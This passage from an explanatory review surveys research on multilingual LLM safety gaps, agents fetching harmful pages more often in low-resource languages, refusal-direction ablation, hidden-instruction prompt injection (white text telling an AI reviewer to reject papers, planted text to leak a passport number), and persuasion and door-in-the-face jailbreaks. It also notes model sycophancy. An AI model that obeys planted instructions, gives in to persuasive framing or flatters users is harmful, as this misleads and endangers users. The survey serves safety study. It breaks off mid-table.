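- δ, the change in that ability in a particular language
- β, the difficulty of answering the request safely in English
- γ, the extra difficulty of every request in a particular language
- τ, the extra difficulty of this one request in that language, beyond β and γ
- α, how sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones

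English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

Suppose that α = 1, θ = 2 and β = δ = 0. In English, the chance of a safe answer is σ(2), or 88%. In a language where γ = 0.3 and τ = 1.2, it is σ(2 − 1.5) = σ(0.5), or 62%. If only γ applied, it would be 85%, so most of the drop comes from τ, which is specific to this request in this language.

The data alone can't separate γ from τ. Raising γ for Bengali by 0.5 and lowering every Bengali τ by 0.5 would leave all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that τ is small for most other requests. In simulations, this selection method worked well when some requests were harder in translation and others easier, but it did little better than chance when 40% of requests had gaps in the same direction.

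Given one safe and one unsafe result that were not used to fit it, the formula ranked them correctly 94% of the time with τ and 89% without it. Language and type of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in τ, so a developer who knew only that a model was weak in Swahili or on fraud would miss most of these gaps.

### Mistranslated prompts

Deng and colleagues used native speakers to translate MultiJail, but many translations were still flawed. Zhang and colleagues had other native speakers rate all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts. The raters found 40 translations poor or unintelligible and another 66 noticeably flawed, which is 11% in total. In the Bengali version of a question about hot-wiring a car, the user asks about heating the car up. Only 43% of the responses to this prompt counted as safe, but the mistranslation makes this poor evidence that Bengali safeguards are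 weak.

Overall, though, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. The link was even weaker on XSafety, the benchmark from *All Languages Matter*, which relies on Google Translate. Bad translations mattered mainly for the most extreme values. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the largest τ, compared with the two expected by chance.

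Poor translation may still be a cause in some languages, because the comparison is between prompts within a single language. If nearly all translations into a language are bad, γ will absorb most of the effect and τ won't show it. No native speakers rated the Swahili or Javanese prompts, so the results for those languages depend on automatic quality scores, which agreed only loosely with the human raters in Bengali.

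### Concepts of harm that do not carry over

An accurate translation of a harmful prompt may not convey the same harm. For example, a request for someone's US Social Security number may not look sensitive in a country that has no such number. Native speakers examined 30 accurately translated prompts with very large τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. In five of these, the translated request seemed to them less threatening, less specific or different in tone. Zhang and colleagues call such mismatches a plausible contributing cause of large τ. They had no comparison group of prompts with small τ, so the study does not show how often the reviewers would find mismatches in those.

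They also report that large τ values are concentrated in physical harms, such as theft and weapons. They connect this to Peng and Søgaard's earlier finding that models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones. But the evidence for theft depends heavily on the hot-wiring question. Theft accounts for 18 of the 100 largest τ values, and those 18 average 4.0, the highest of any category. At least seven of them are translations of that one question. Without those seven, the average falls to about 2.1, roughly the same as for discrimination, which is supposed to be an abstract harm. The average for weapons is 2.7, so some difference between physical and abstract harms may remain.

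A better test would compare a literal translation with a version rewritten for the local culture. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) introduces a dataset of such pairs in Twi, Amharic, Hausa and Swahili.

### Tokenization

A multilingual tokenizer divides a fixed vocabulary among all its languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) notes that the division is very uneven and that low-resource languages get the smallest share. A common English word is usually a single token, while a word in a low-resource language may be split into several. Researchers call the average number of tokens per word "fertility."

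Models generally perform worse in languages with higher fertility (more tokens per word). *The Token Tax* (2025) found lower accuracy in these languages in all 50 comparisons across ten models and five subjects, though the link was statistically significant in only 24. In the 12 that passed a stricter test, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. High-fertility languages also have less training text, so these losses can't be attributed to tokenization alone. The study did not measure refusals.

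*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user regardless of the facts, in low-resource languages. The exceptions were Sarvam-M and Gemma 3, whose tokenizers handle Indian scripts efficiently. In the Indian languages those tokenizers target, the two models were no more sycophantic than in high-resource languages. They were more sycophantic in Khmer and Lao, where fertility (the average number of tokens per word) was high. The paper presents this as evidence that inefficient tokenization causes sycophancy, but a developer who designs a tokenizer for Indian languages probably also trains the model on more Indian text. Separating the two effects would require training the same model on the same text with two different tokenizers.

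The evidence against tokenization isn't conclusive either. *IndicSafe* (2026) tried two multilingual tokenizers on prompts in 12 South Asian languages and found no unreadable tokens. This rules out missing characters but not excessive fragmentation, and the chatbots in the study used different tokenizers. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.011) between τ and how much translation lengthened a prompt in tokens, but γ would again absorb any effect that applies to the whole language.

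### Models that are least safe in English

A shortage of data can't explain all the differences, because it would make every model safest in English. Of the 61 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested in ten languages, 22 were least safe in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Counting each model once, at its standard setting, six of 16 were least safe in English.

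Grok had by far the largest gap, giving unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. For its non-reasoning versions, which answer without working through the problem first, the rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. DeepSeek gave unsafe answers to only about 3% of requests overall, so its reversal involves far fewer unsafe answers.

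Zhang and colleagues tested whether Grok looked safer in Bengali only because it hadn't understood the question, much as GPT-4 had seemed fairly safe in Hmong. They used another model, GPT-4.1 mini, to look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's responses, and it found them in 2.2% of responses across the three low-resource languages and about 4% of those in Javanese. Excluding these responses changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point, and English remained at least six points worse. They also read 300 prompts and responses from the configurations that did worst in English. The English replies complied in detail, while the low-resource ones were short refusals.

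The reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety. Eight of these were GPT configurations that had not been least safe in English on MultiJail, so whether a model shows the reversal depends partly on the test. In 2023, all four models in *All Languages Matter* were less safe on XSafety in every other language than in English.

Nobody has explained the reversal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently, which would fit the differences between model families. They think the prompts' English origin is unlikely to be the cause, since all the models received the same prompts and only some did worse in English.

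Their choice of models limits how far the result applies. They tested only company-hosted models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, and no open models like those that did so badly in Bengali in the tests by Atil and colleagues. English was the least safe language on average across the whole dataset, but more than a quarter of the configurations were Grok, and the average might well have been different with fewer Grok models.

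### The refusal direction

All of these studies infer causes from a model's answers, but researchers can also examine the internals of open models. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. They called the difference between the two averages the refusal direction. Removing it from the activations largely stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Refusal therefore depends on this direction. Changing it requires access to the model's internals, which ordinary chatbot users don't have.

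In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues tested whether 14 languages share this pattern, using several open models. Cancelling the English pattern made the models comply with far more harmful requests in the other languages too. Cancelling the German, Chinese or Thai pattern worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90%. The researchers concluded that the pattern is shared by all languages in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests.

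Adding the English pattern to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, cut compliance to zero in most languages. Yoruba was the exception, with compliance falling only from 58% to 28%.

Wang and colleagues think safeguards fail outside English because models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly. For Llama 3.1 8B, their separation score, where higher is better, was 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. But the score doesn't reliably show which languages are safe. Llama complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German, but with 82.9% in Yoruba, where the score was higher, at 0.32. The researchers attribute the Yoruba score to its harmful prompts forming a tight cluster, which raises the score even when that cluster lies close to the harmless one.

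Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment with three more languages and a single model, Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests:

| Language | Unmodified model | English pattern cancelled | English pattern added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% |
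| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% |

The unmodified model complied with 4.9% of the requests in English. The English pattern affects refusal in all three languages, but adding it restores only some of the missing refusals in Bashkir and Tajik.

Not all the patterns from other languages worked on English. Cancelling the Belarusian pattern raised compliance in English to 93%, but cancelling the Tajik one raised it only to 33%, and cancelling the Bashkir one left it at 6%. Ivanova concludes that the patterns are universal only to a degree, and that a pattern transfers well only from a language in which the model already refuses fairly often.

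The model complied so often in Bashkir and Tajik that there was little room for an increase. Ivanova therefore calculates what share of the remaining room each intervention used up:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

For the English pattern in Bashkir, this is (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879), or 81%, even though compliance rose by less than ten points. For the Bashkir pattern in Bashkir, it is −130%, because the model refused more often after the change.

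Cancelling the Tajik pattern raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, which is 63% of the largest possible increase. Ivanova's claim that the Bashkir and Tajik patterns don't reliably affect refusal in any language therefore seems a little too strong.

The results don't necessarily mean that the model has a separate refusal mechanism for Bashkir. Researchers find the refusal pattern by comparing harmful with harmless requests. If a model answers nearly all of both, the comparison contains little trace of refusal, so the pattern should be weak. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir pattern resembled the English one more closely in later layers than in the layer she used. She translated with Google's software and checked the translations through Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native knowledge of the three languages.

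### Harm that the model registers but does not refuse

A model could answer a harmful request in Yoruba because it doesn't recognize the harm, or because it recognizes the harm and answers anyway. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) investigated which explanation is right by testing three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages.

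A harmfulness score built from activations in ten high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts well in the other languages, including in many cases where the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages, and fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse.

This result counts against the idea that pretraining left the models unable to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in Yoruba or Khmer. They seem to have learned the difference, but not to refuse reliably based on it. This suggests that safety training is more responsible for the failures than Shen and colleagues concluded, though their Llama 2 was an older model that was probably less capable in these languages. However, a score that researchers can calculate from a model's activations may not reflect information that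 the model uses.

Aziz and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no retraining. A small classifier uses the model's activations to classify each prompt, then strengthens the harmfulness pattern if the prompt is classified as harmful and removes it if not. The classifier needed only 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. The repair widened the gap between the models' refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in those languages from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points.

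The classifier worked less well for Llama than for Gemma. On MultiJail, which wasn't used to train it, the best version for Gemma was right about 93% of the time, weighting harmful and harmless prompts equally, compared with about 77% for Llama. Some harmful prompts still got an answer after the researchers added the pattern, so a weak signal can't be the only reason models fail to refuse.

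## Language and the safety of agents that use tools

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. The surrounding software describes each tool to the model. To use one, the model writes a short structured request, for example the tool's name followed by a web address. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's sequence of tokens, and the model continues from there.

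An agent that uses tools has two chances to stop a harmful request. It can decline to call the tool, a decision called tool admission, or it can call the tool, read the result and then refuse to help. A change of language could weaken either decision, and a single rate of harmful outcomes wouldn't show which.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured the two decisions separately. They paired each of 296 harmful requests from HarmBench with a web page that directly helps with the task. The user gave the model the request and the page's address, and the model decided whether to fetch the page. The software always returned the same saved copy. The researchers then changed the language of the request, the page or the answer, one at a time, using English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

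They tested four small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters), two mid-sized open ones (27 and 31 billion) and four commercial ones: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Whether to fetch the page

The models fetched the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and for an average of 67.4% in the other six languages. The average rose for all ten models, but by very different amounts:

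| Models | English | Chinese and Hindi | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open | 61.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% |
| Mid-sized open | 33.1% | 41.0% | 39.9% |
| Commercial | 39.1% | 43.7% | 70.9% |

Eighty of the 296 requests are for copyrighted text, and the models fetched most of those pages even when asked in English. Excluding these requests, the commercial models' rate is 24.9% in English, 26.6% in Chinese and Hindi, and 60.2% in the four lower-resource languages. Nearly all of the increase over English is therefore in the lower-resource languages.

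More tool calls don't necessarily mean weaker safeguards. A model that finds Igbo difficult might fetch any page that a user mentions, perhaps because the page could help it work out what the user wants. Nawal and colleagues therefore ran a control with the same addresses and pages, in which the user asked only for a summary:

| Models | Harmful, English | Harmless, English | Harmful, Igbo | Harmless, Igbo |
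|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open | 61.7% | 97.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% |
| Commercial | 39.1% | 95.5% | 73.3% | 95.3% |

The commercial models fetched pages for harmless requests more often than for harmful ones, by about 56 percentage points in English but only 22 in Igbo. Their decisions to fetch therefore distinguished harmful from harmless requests much less well in Igbo. The small models barely distinguished them in Igbo, with a gap of 1.4 points. The harmless requests served as a control, but their fetch rate was already so high in English that it had little room to rise, so the control can't completely rule out a general tendency to fetch more in Igbo.

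The small models mostly couldn't read the Igbo requests. In a separate test without tools, the researchers asked each model to summarize the request in English and say whether it was harmful. The small models identified the goal of 99% of the English requests but only 10% of the Igbo ones. A model can fetch a page just by copying its address, without understanding the sentence around the address.

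The commercial models identified the goal of 73.5% of the Igbo requests and over 90% of those in the other three lower-resource languages. They also labelled about three-quarters of the Igbo requests harmful, yet they fetched the page for nearly three-quarters of them. Even with the least possible overlap between those two groups, the models fetched the page for nearly half of all the Igbo requests despite labelling them harmful when asked directly. In English that share can't exceed 39.1%, because the models fetched the page for only that share of requests. A failure to recognize the harm therefore can't explain the whole increase in fetching from English to Igbo. Aziz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the internals of smaller models, which often represented requests as harmful without refusing them.

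Bad translation explains some of the increase in Hindi but little of it in Igbo. When a different model translated the requests, the commercial models' increase fell from 4.3 points to 1.0 in Hindi, but only from 34.2 to 29.7 in Igbo. However, no native speakers checked the translated requests.

Unfamiliar scripts don't explain the increase either, since Igbo uses Latin letters. When Nawal and colleagues rewrote the Hindi and Chinese requests in Latin letters, the share of pages the commercial models fetched rose from 43% to 70% for Hindi and from 44% to 74% for Chinese. Many people type Hindi this way, so the native-script figure probably understates how often these models would fetch a harmful page for Hindi speakers.

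Translating each request back into English before the model saw it lowered the commercial models' rate from 73.3% to 50.0% in Igbo and from 55.0% to 42.7% in Swahili, but didn't help in Chinese. Nawal and colleagues stress that a gap remains, since the rate for the original English requests was 39.1%, but translation removed about two-thirds of the gap in Igbo.

The pattern also appeared when the user gave no web address and the model had to choose a page itself. The four commercial models called the tool for 14.9% of harmful requests in English and 57.9% in Igbo. Some of the Igbo calls went to irrelevant or safety-related pages, but the models looked for help with the harmful task in 46.0% of Igbo requests, compared with 14.8% of English ones.

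### What the models did with it

Once the models had fetched an English page, the small and commercial ones moved in opposite directions. The table shows the estimated outcomes for requests in English and in the four lower-resource languages:

| Models and request language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unusable answer | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open, English | 64.3% | 25.7% | 8.2% | 1.8% |
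| Small open, lower-resource | 52.7% | 24.1% | 22.0% | 1.1% |
| Commercial, English | 46.5% | 47.9% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Commercial, lower-resource | 60.7% | 32.4% | 5.1% | 1.9% |

The small models gave fewer harmful answers in Igbo or Lao than in English because more of their answers were vague, mistaken or incoherent. They did not refuse more often, though the first column alone could make them look safer in those languages. The commercial models understood most of the requests and could use the page, so when they refused less often, their harmful answers increased.

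This is clearer without the copyright requests. When a small model had understood a request in a lower-resource language in the separate test, it gave harmful answers 71.0% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the same requests in English. When it hadn't understood, the rate was 53.7%, compared with 63.8% in English.

A model could give a harmful answer to a request it hadn't understood, probably because the English page already contained the harmful content and the model only had to repeat or summarize it. Weak language ability therefore protects people less here than it did when GPT-4 gave muddled replies in Hmong.

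The rate of harm after fetching covers only the requests that led to a fetched page, so it can fall while overall harm rises. For the small models, the share of scorable requests that ended in both a fetched page and a harmful answer rose from 32.3% in English to 45.8% in Swahili. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse at both stages in Igbo than in English. In English it fetched 21.3% of the pages and answered 44.4% of those requests harmfully, which is 9.5% of all requests. In Igbo it fetched 77.4% of the pages and answered 79.9% of those requests harmfully, which is 62% of all requests.

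These harm rates depend on GPT-4o, which graded the answers. Native speakers agreed with its exact scores 78–85% of the time in English, Chinese and Hindi, but none checked its grades in the four lower-resource languages. A second judge model rated fewer answers harmful than GPT-4o did in all four. The figures for fetching are more reliable, since software can count tool calls without a judge.

### Refusal, deflection and unusable output

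Nawal and colleagues then kept the request in English, translated the page and told the model to answer in the page's language. GPT-4o graded the answers for harm, and another model sorted those graded as not harmful into refusals, language deflections and unusable answers. A refusal rejects the task or offers a safe alternative. A language deflection declines because of the language of the page or the answer, for example by asking for a translation. An unusable answer may be generic, misunderstand the task or make no sense.

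For Igbo, refusals made up 81.3% of the commercial models' non-harmful answers but only 8.9% of the small models'. Of the small models' non-harmful answers, another 19.3% were deflections, which offer little protection because the user can supply the translation, and 69.6% were unusable. Even in Chinese and Hindi, only 40% of the small models' non-harmful answers were refusals.

Some of the generic answers may have been deliberate attempts to avoid helping. Even if no generic answer counts as a failure, deflections and unusable answers make up 62.5% of the small models' non-harmful answers in Igbo and Swahili. No human checked how the audit sorted the answers.

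Translating only the page had little effect, lowering the average rate of harmful answers by 0.9 points for the small models and 3.1 for the commercial ones, which nearly always still answered in English. Telling the commercial models to answer in the page's language instead of English raised the rate from 50.3% to 57.4% on the requests where they fetched the page under both instructions. The increase was 12.3 points in Chinese and Hindi but only 1.4 in Igbo and Swahili, where a large drop for GPT-4.1 in Swahili offset other increases. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English.

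### Hidden instructions in other languages

In all these tests the user wanted the harmful result, whereas in indirect prompt injection the user is the victim of harmful text in a page the agent reads. Researchers have far less evidence on how language affects this attack. Zhang and colleagues tested jailbreaks on 16 models and Migone tested them in 78 languages, but the main experiments on foreign-language injection are three small ones that cover four models in total. *MIPIAD* (2026), which presents a detector for English and Bengali, also calls the multilingual side of the problem underexplored.

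Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, tested a model acting as a peer reviewer. They took 484 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted and hid an instruction in white text on the first page, telling the reviewer to reject the paper. A small open Llama 3 model then scored each paper out of ten, with and without the instruction:

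| Language of the hidden text | Average change in score | Papers with a harsher decision |
|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.2% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.0% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 88.0% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 19.8% |

The paper understates one of its results. It describes the English instruction as overturning more than half of the acceptances, but by its formula the 52.5% is a share of all 484 papers, including those the model hadn't accepted. Since nearly every decision became harsher, the instruction probably overturned almost all of the acceptances.

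Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model follows Arabic instructions less reliably, which would be another case of weak ability looking like safety. Extracting text from a PDF can also garble Arabic, which runs from right to left, and they don't report checking for that. The Arabic text still changed 37% of the decisions, almost as often for the better as for the worse.

Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, planted instructions in passages that two open models were rating for relevance to a search query. Without these instructions, GPT-OSS-20B rated 22% of passages higher than human raters did (19% elsewhere in the paper). The rate rose to 69% with English instructions and 38% with Russian ones, but stayed between 18% and 28% with the other six languages. Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 26%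 to 54% with English instructions and to 62% with Russian ones, the highest of any language. The most effective language for an attack is therefore not always English and can differ between models.

In both experiments, models assigned scores. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) includes a small test with a more serious outcome, in which planted text tries to make an undefended Gemini 2.0 leak a user's passport number. Translating the English attacks into German, Spanish, French and Chinese made 74% of them less successful, especially those that had worked best. Some weaker attacks improved, most of all in Chinese. But an automated search had found these attacks in English, so translation may have lost the exact wording that made them work. An attacker who searched directly in Chinese might do better, and the paper says it isn't a systematic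 study of other languages.

In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) tested agents in 12 languages and found weaker security outside English. They translated the user's instruction but left the adversarial text unchanged, so their result concerns users who write to an agent in languages such as Korean or Hindi, rather than attackers who write in those languages.

Experiments with encoded or garbled text are sometimes grouped with this work. In *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues gave 14 models ten harmful requests, each disguised in four ways, such as Base64. They report average success rates of 38% to 52%. The attacks are jailbreaks, not prompt injections as the title says, because the harmful request comes from the user. The rates count unrelated and unclear replies as successes, so several open models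 that couldn't decode Base64 at all raised the average with irrelevant replies.

Government institutes have tried to build this distinction into their scoring. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe a joint test of two agents in nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were malicious, and others were harmless but led the agent to a file with a planted instruction. On a malicious task, the agent passed only if it refused outright. On a harmless task with a planted instruction, it failed if it obeyed the instruction or refused the user's task. Human annotators could mark a case as not assessable when a technical failure hid what the agent would have done. The institutes ran the test in July 2025, mainly to improve testing methods. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no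 later joint exercise that they had published.

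## Persuasion, threats and emotional pressure

A user can also write a request in plain English and change only how they present it. They might praise the model, claim that an expert approves, or warn that something terrible will happen if it refuses. In the largest experiment on persuasion, these cues raised compliance well above the controls, though some persuasive prompts apparently worked less well than just asking. There is less evidence on threats, because most experiments have used exam questions instead of harmful requests.

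### Goal and framing

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) divides every prompt into a goal, which is the task the user wants done, and a framing, which is the way the prompt presents that task. The distinction comes from framing theory in psychology, where a standard example describes the same treatment as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. In a goal-preserving framing attack, the attacker keeps a harmful goal and changes the framing until the model complies.

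Farzam and colleagues represent the model's decision with a score:

Π = ω(F) · (r − b)

The list r holds the rewards of doing the task, one for each consideration, and b holds the penalties. The list ω(F) holds the weight that framing F gives each consideration. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching entry and adding the results. The model complies if Π exceeds a threshold U, which it learned in training.

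Suppose there are two considerations, being helpful and avoiding harm, with r − b = (4, −6) and U = 0. If a plain request gives each consideration a weight of 0.5, the score is 2 − 3 = −1 and the model refuses. If a new framing changes the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 2.8 − 1.8 = 1 and the model complies, even though the task is as useful and as harmful as before.

This is close to the idea of competing objectives, with the framing determining which objective the model follows. Farzam and colleagues assume the formula and did not estimate its weights from a real model. The formula also assumes that framing never changes how harmful the task is. But if a user truthfully says they are a nurse asking about a dangerous dose, the answer is less likely to hurt anyone, so the claim changes b as well as the weights. Farzam and colleagues point out that goal and framing can't be fully independent,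 since not every goal makes sense in every framing.

Some rewordings also change the goal of the request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models complied every time with 263 of the rewritten requests. The user no longer gets the instructions or code, so this is not a framing attack.

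### Four kinds of pressure

Framing includes several kinds of pressure that studies often mix. Persuasion uses a reason or social cue that tends to make people agree, such as praise, popularity or an expert's approval. Deception is a false statement about who is asking or why. A threat is a statement that something bad will happen to the model, the user or someone else if the model refuses. An emotional appeal expresses a feeling, such as distress or disappointment, without stating a consequence.

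Persuasion, threats and emotional pressure overlap. A user who says they will lose their job unless the model helps is making an emotional appeal and arguably a threat, and may also be lying. Nobody can recognize the lie from the prompt alone, because a pharmacist and someone posing as one can type the same words.

Researchers also classify persuasion and threats differently. The largest persuasion study counts a time limit as persuasion, under scarcity. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Samancioglu, 2025) counts an urgent deadline as a threat, and does the same for reminding the model that it is the expert.

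*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) is an early catalogue of 40 persuasion techniques from social science, which Zeng and colleagues used to reword harmful requests persuasively and automatically. The reworded requests succeeded more than 92% of the time on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B Chat. Zeng and colleagues also observed that more advanced models were easier to persuade, possibly because they understood persuasion better. Those models are now several generations old, and later results don't clearly support a general trend.

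### Seven principles, 126,000 conversations

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled test of persuasion on language models. The team, which includes the psychologist Robert Cialdini, tested his seven principles of influence on three models that reason before answering: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Every request asked how to make a regulated substance.

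For each principle, the team wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that left the principle out. They tested every combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt types 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. The models complied with 35.3% of the control prompts and 51.3% of the persuasive ones.

The same team had published a pilot, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), on GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. The last column of the table gives the pilot's results for a request to insult the user. The second column lists the cues used in the 2026 study.

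| Principle | What the persuasive prompt changed | Control | Persuasive | Rise in points | Rise in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert asks, not a stranger | 25% | 35% | 10 | 40 |
| Commitment | The model has already answered a milder request | 47% | 83% | 36 | 81 |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% | 7 | 22 |
| Reciprocity | The user has put more effort into helping the model | 24% | 31% | 7 | 11 |
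| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% | 9 | 72 |
| Social proof | Other people commonly do the same | 57% | 76% | 19 | 6 |
| Unity | A relative asks, not a stranger | 23% | 45% | 22 | 45 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. The size of the rise varied widely. Commitment alone accounts for about a third of the average effect, and without it the average rise would be about 12 points instead of 16. Individual cases could be far more extreme than the averages. *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, from Knowledge at Wharton, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance for one substance rose from 6% to 66% when the request came from a relative.

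In the pilot, which covered 28,000 conversations and also included a request about a restricted substance, persuasion raised compliance from about 33% to 72%. Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in 2026 to the harder request and the newer models' ability to reason. They may be right, but the wording and grading also changed, so the comparison can't show how much more resistant the newer models are.

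The pilot's main request was also fairly mild. Several of its prompts told the model that the user wouldn't mind being insulted, so a refusal would protect nobody. The ranking of the principles isn't stable either. Scarcity added 72 points in the pilot and 9 in 2026, while the effect of social proof tripled. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading either set of results as a ranking.

### How the requests and answers were chosen and graded

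Meincke and colleagues ran a pilot on every candidate substance, then drew one per pharmacological category from those for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, because a small push would have no visible effect on a request that every model always refuses. It also means that the 16-point rise applies to borderline requests.

Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%, which multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.9 (from 0.55 to 1.05). If it multiplied the odds equally for a request that models grant 1% of the time, compliance would rise only to about 1.9%. Whether the effect carries over to such requests is unknown. Persuasion might not affect requests that models have learned to refuse firmly, or it might increase the odds by a larger factor.

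The 51.3% includes conversations that produced only partial answers. The team graded answers on three levels. A partial answer named some ingredients but withheld details such as amounts or temperatures, and a full one gave specific details. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, reports that the headline rates count compliance "in some capacity". The scale measures how detailed an answer is, not whether the chemistry would work.

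A judge model graded the conversations. Two people also scored a sample of 70, and their scores correlated well with the judge's (about 0.73). This reasonably supports the overall result, but 70 conversations across seven principles are too few to show whether the judge treated each kind of prompt the same way.

Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models often recognize blunt persuasion and then comply much less, so the researchers adjusted the prompts to use subtler cues. For example, they put the time limit in a long list of dull technical details. The study therefore shows what carefully chosen persuasion can do, and an ordinary user who flatters or hurries a model clumsily might do worse than one who just asks. All of the prompts were in English.

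### Persuasion against simply asking

A matched control isolates a persuasion principle only if the two prompts differ in nothing else. Some of the published pairs come close. The two reciprocity prompts supply the same material and differ only in how much effort the user claims to have made, and this pair produced one of the smallest effects. Other pairs differ in more ways. For example, the social-proof prompt adds that students often look for ways to make the substance, which suggests both that many others ask and that the question is a normal part of a course.

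The control rates range from 19% to 57%, even though the models and substances are the same throughout. This 38-point spread is more than twice the average effect of persuasion, so wording details unrelated to the seven principles evidently matter a lot.

The published example of a commitment control is the bare question, with no story around it. If the other commitment controls were equally plain, simply asking worked 47% of the time. Four of the seven persuasive prompts did worse: liking (26%), reciprocity (31%), authority (35%) and unity (45%). In the unity control, a stranger walks up and asks for the recipe, which would make most people wary. Replacing the stranger with a relative may mainly have removed a reason for suspicion that the control had introduced.

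This doesn't undermine the finding that the cues affect the models, but the rise in compliance from 35% to 51% with persuasion doesn't mean that a flattering or authoritative story works better than a direct question. For most of the principles, these figures suggest the opposite.

Commitment is the clear exception, since its control was apparently the bare question and compliance still rose to 83%. But the persuasive version adds an earlier exchange in which the model has written a detailed answer to a related request. The model might then comply because it has already agreed once, or just because it tends to continue in the style of the preceding text. The reciprocity prompts help a little to separate these explanations. In those, the user supplies similar text, the instructions for the milder substance, yet compliance stayed at 24% to 31%. The model's own earlier answer therefore seems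 to matter more than having related text to imitate.

### Asking for less after a refusal

Jordan tested what psychologists call the "door in the face" technique, in which someone makes a large request, gets refused, and then asks for something smaller. It works in the opposite direction from commitment. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those asked directly. Later reviews find a reliable but small effect.

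The experiment used 60 questions, each asking for one negative judgement, such as which institution of a certain kind most deserves a particular criticism. The larger version demanded a complete ranking and described it as beyond dispute. In August 2026, Jordan gave each question to nine models ten times under each condition. An answer counted as compliance only if two judge models agreed.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After a refused larger request |
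|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
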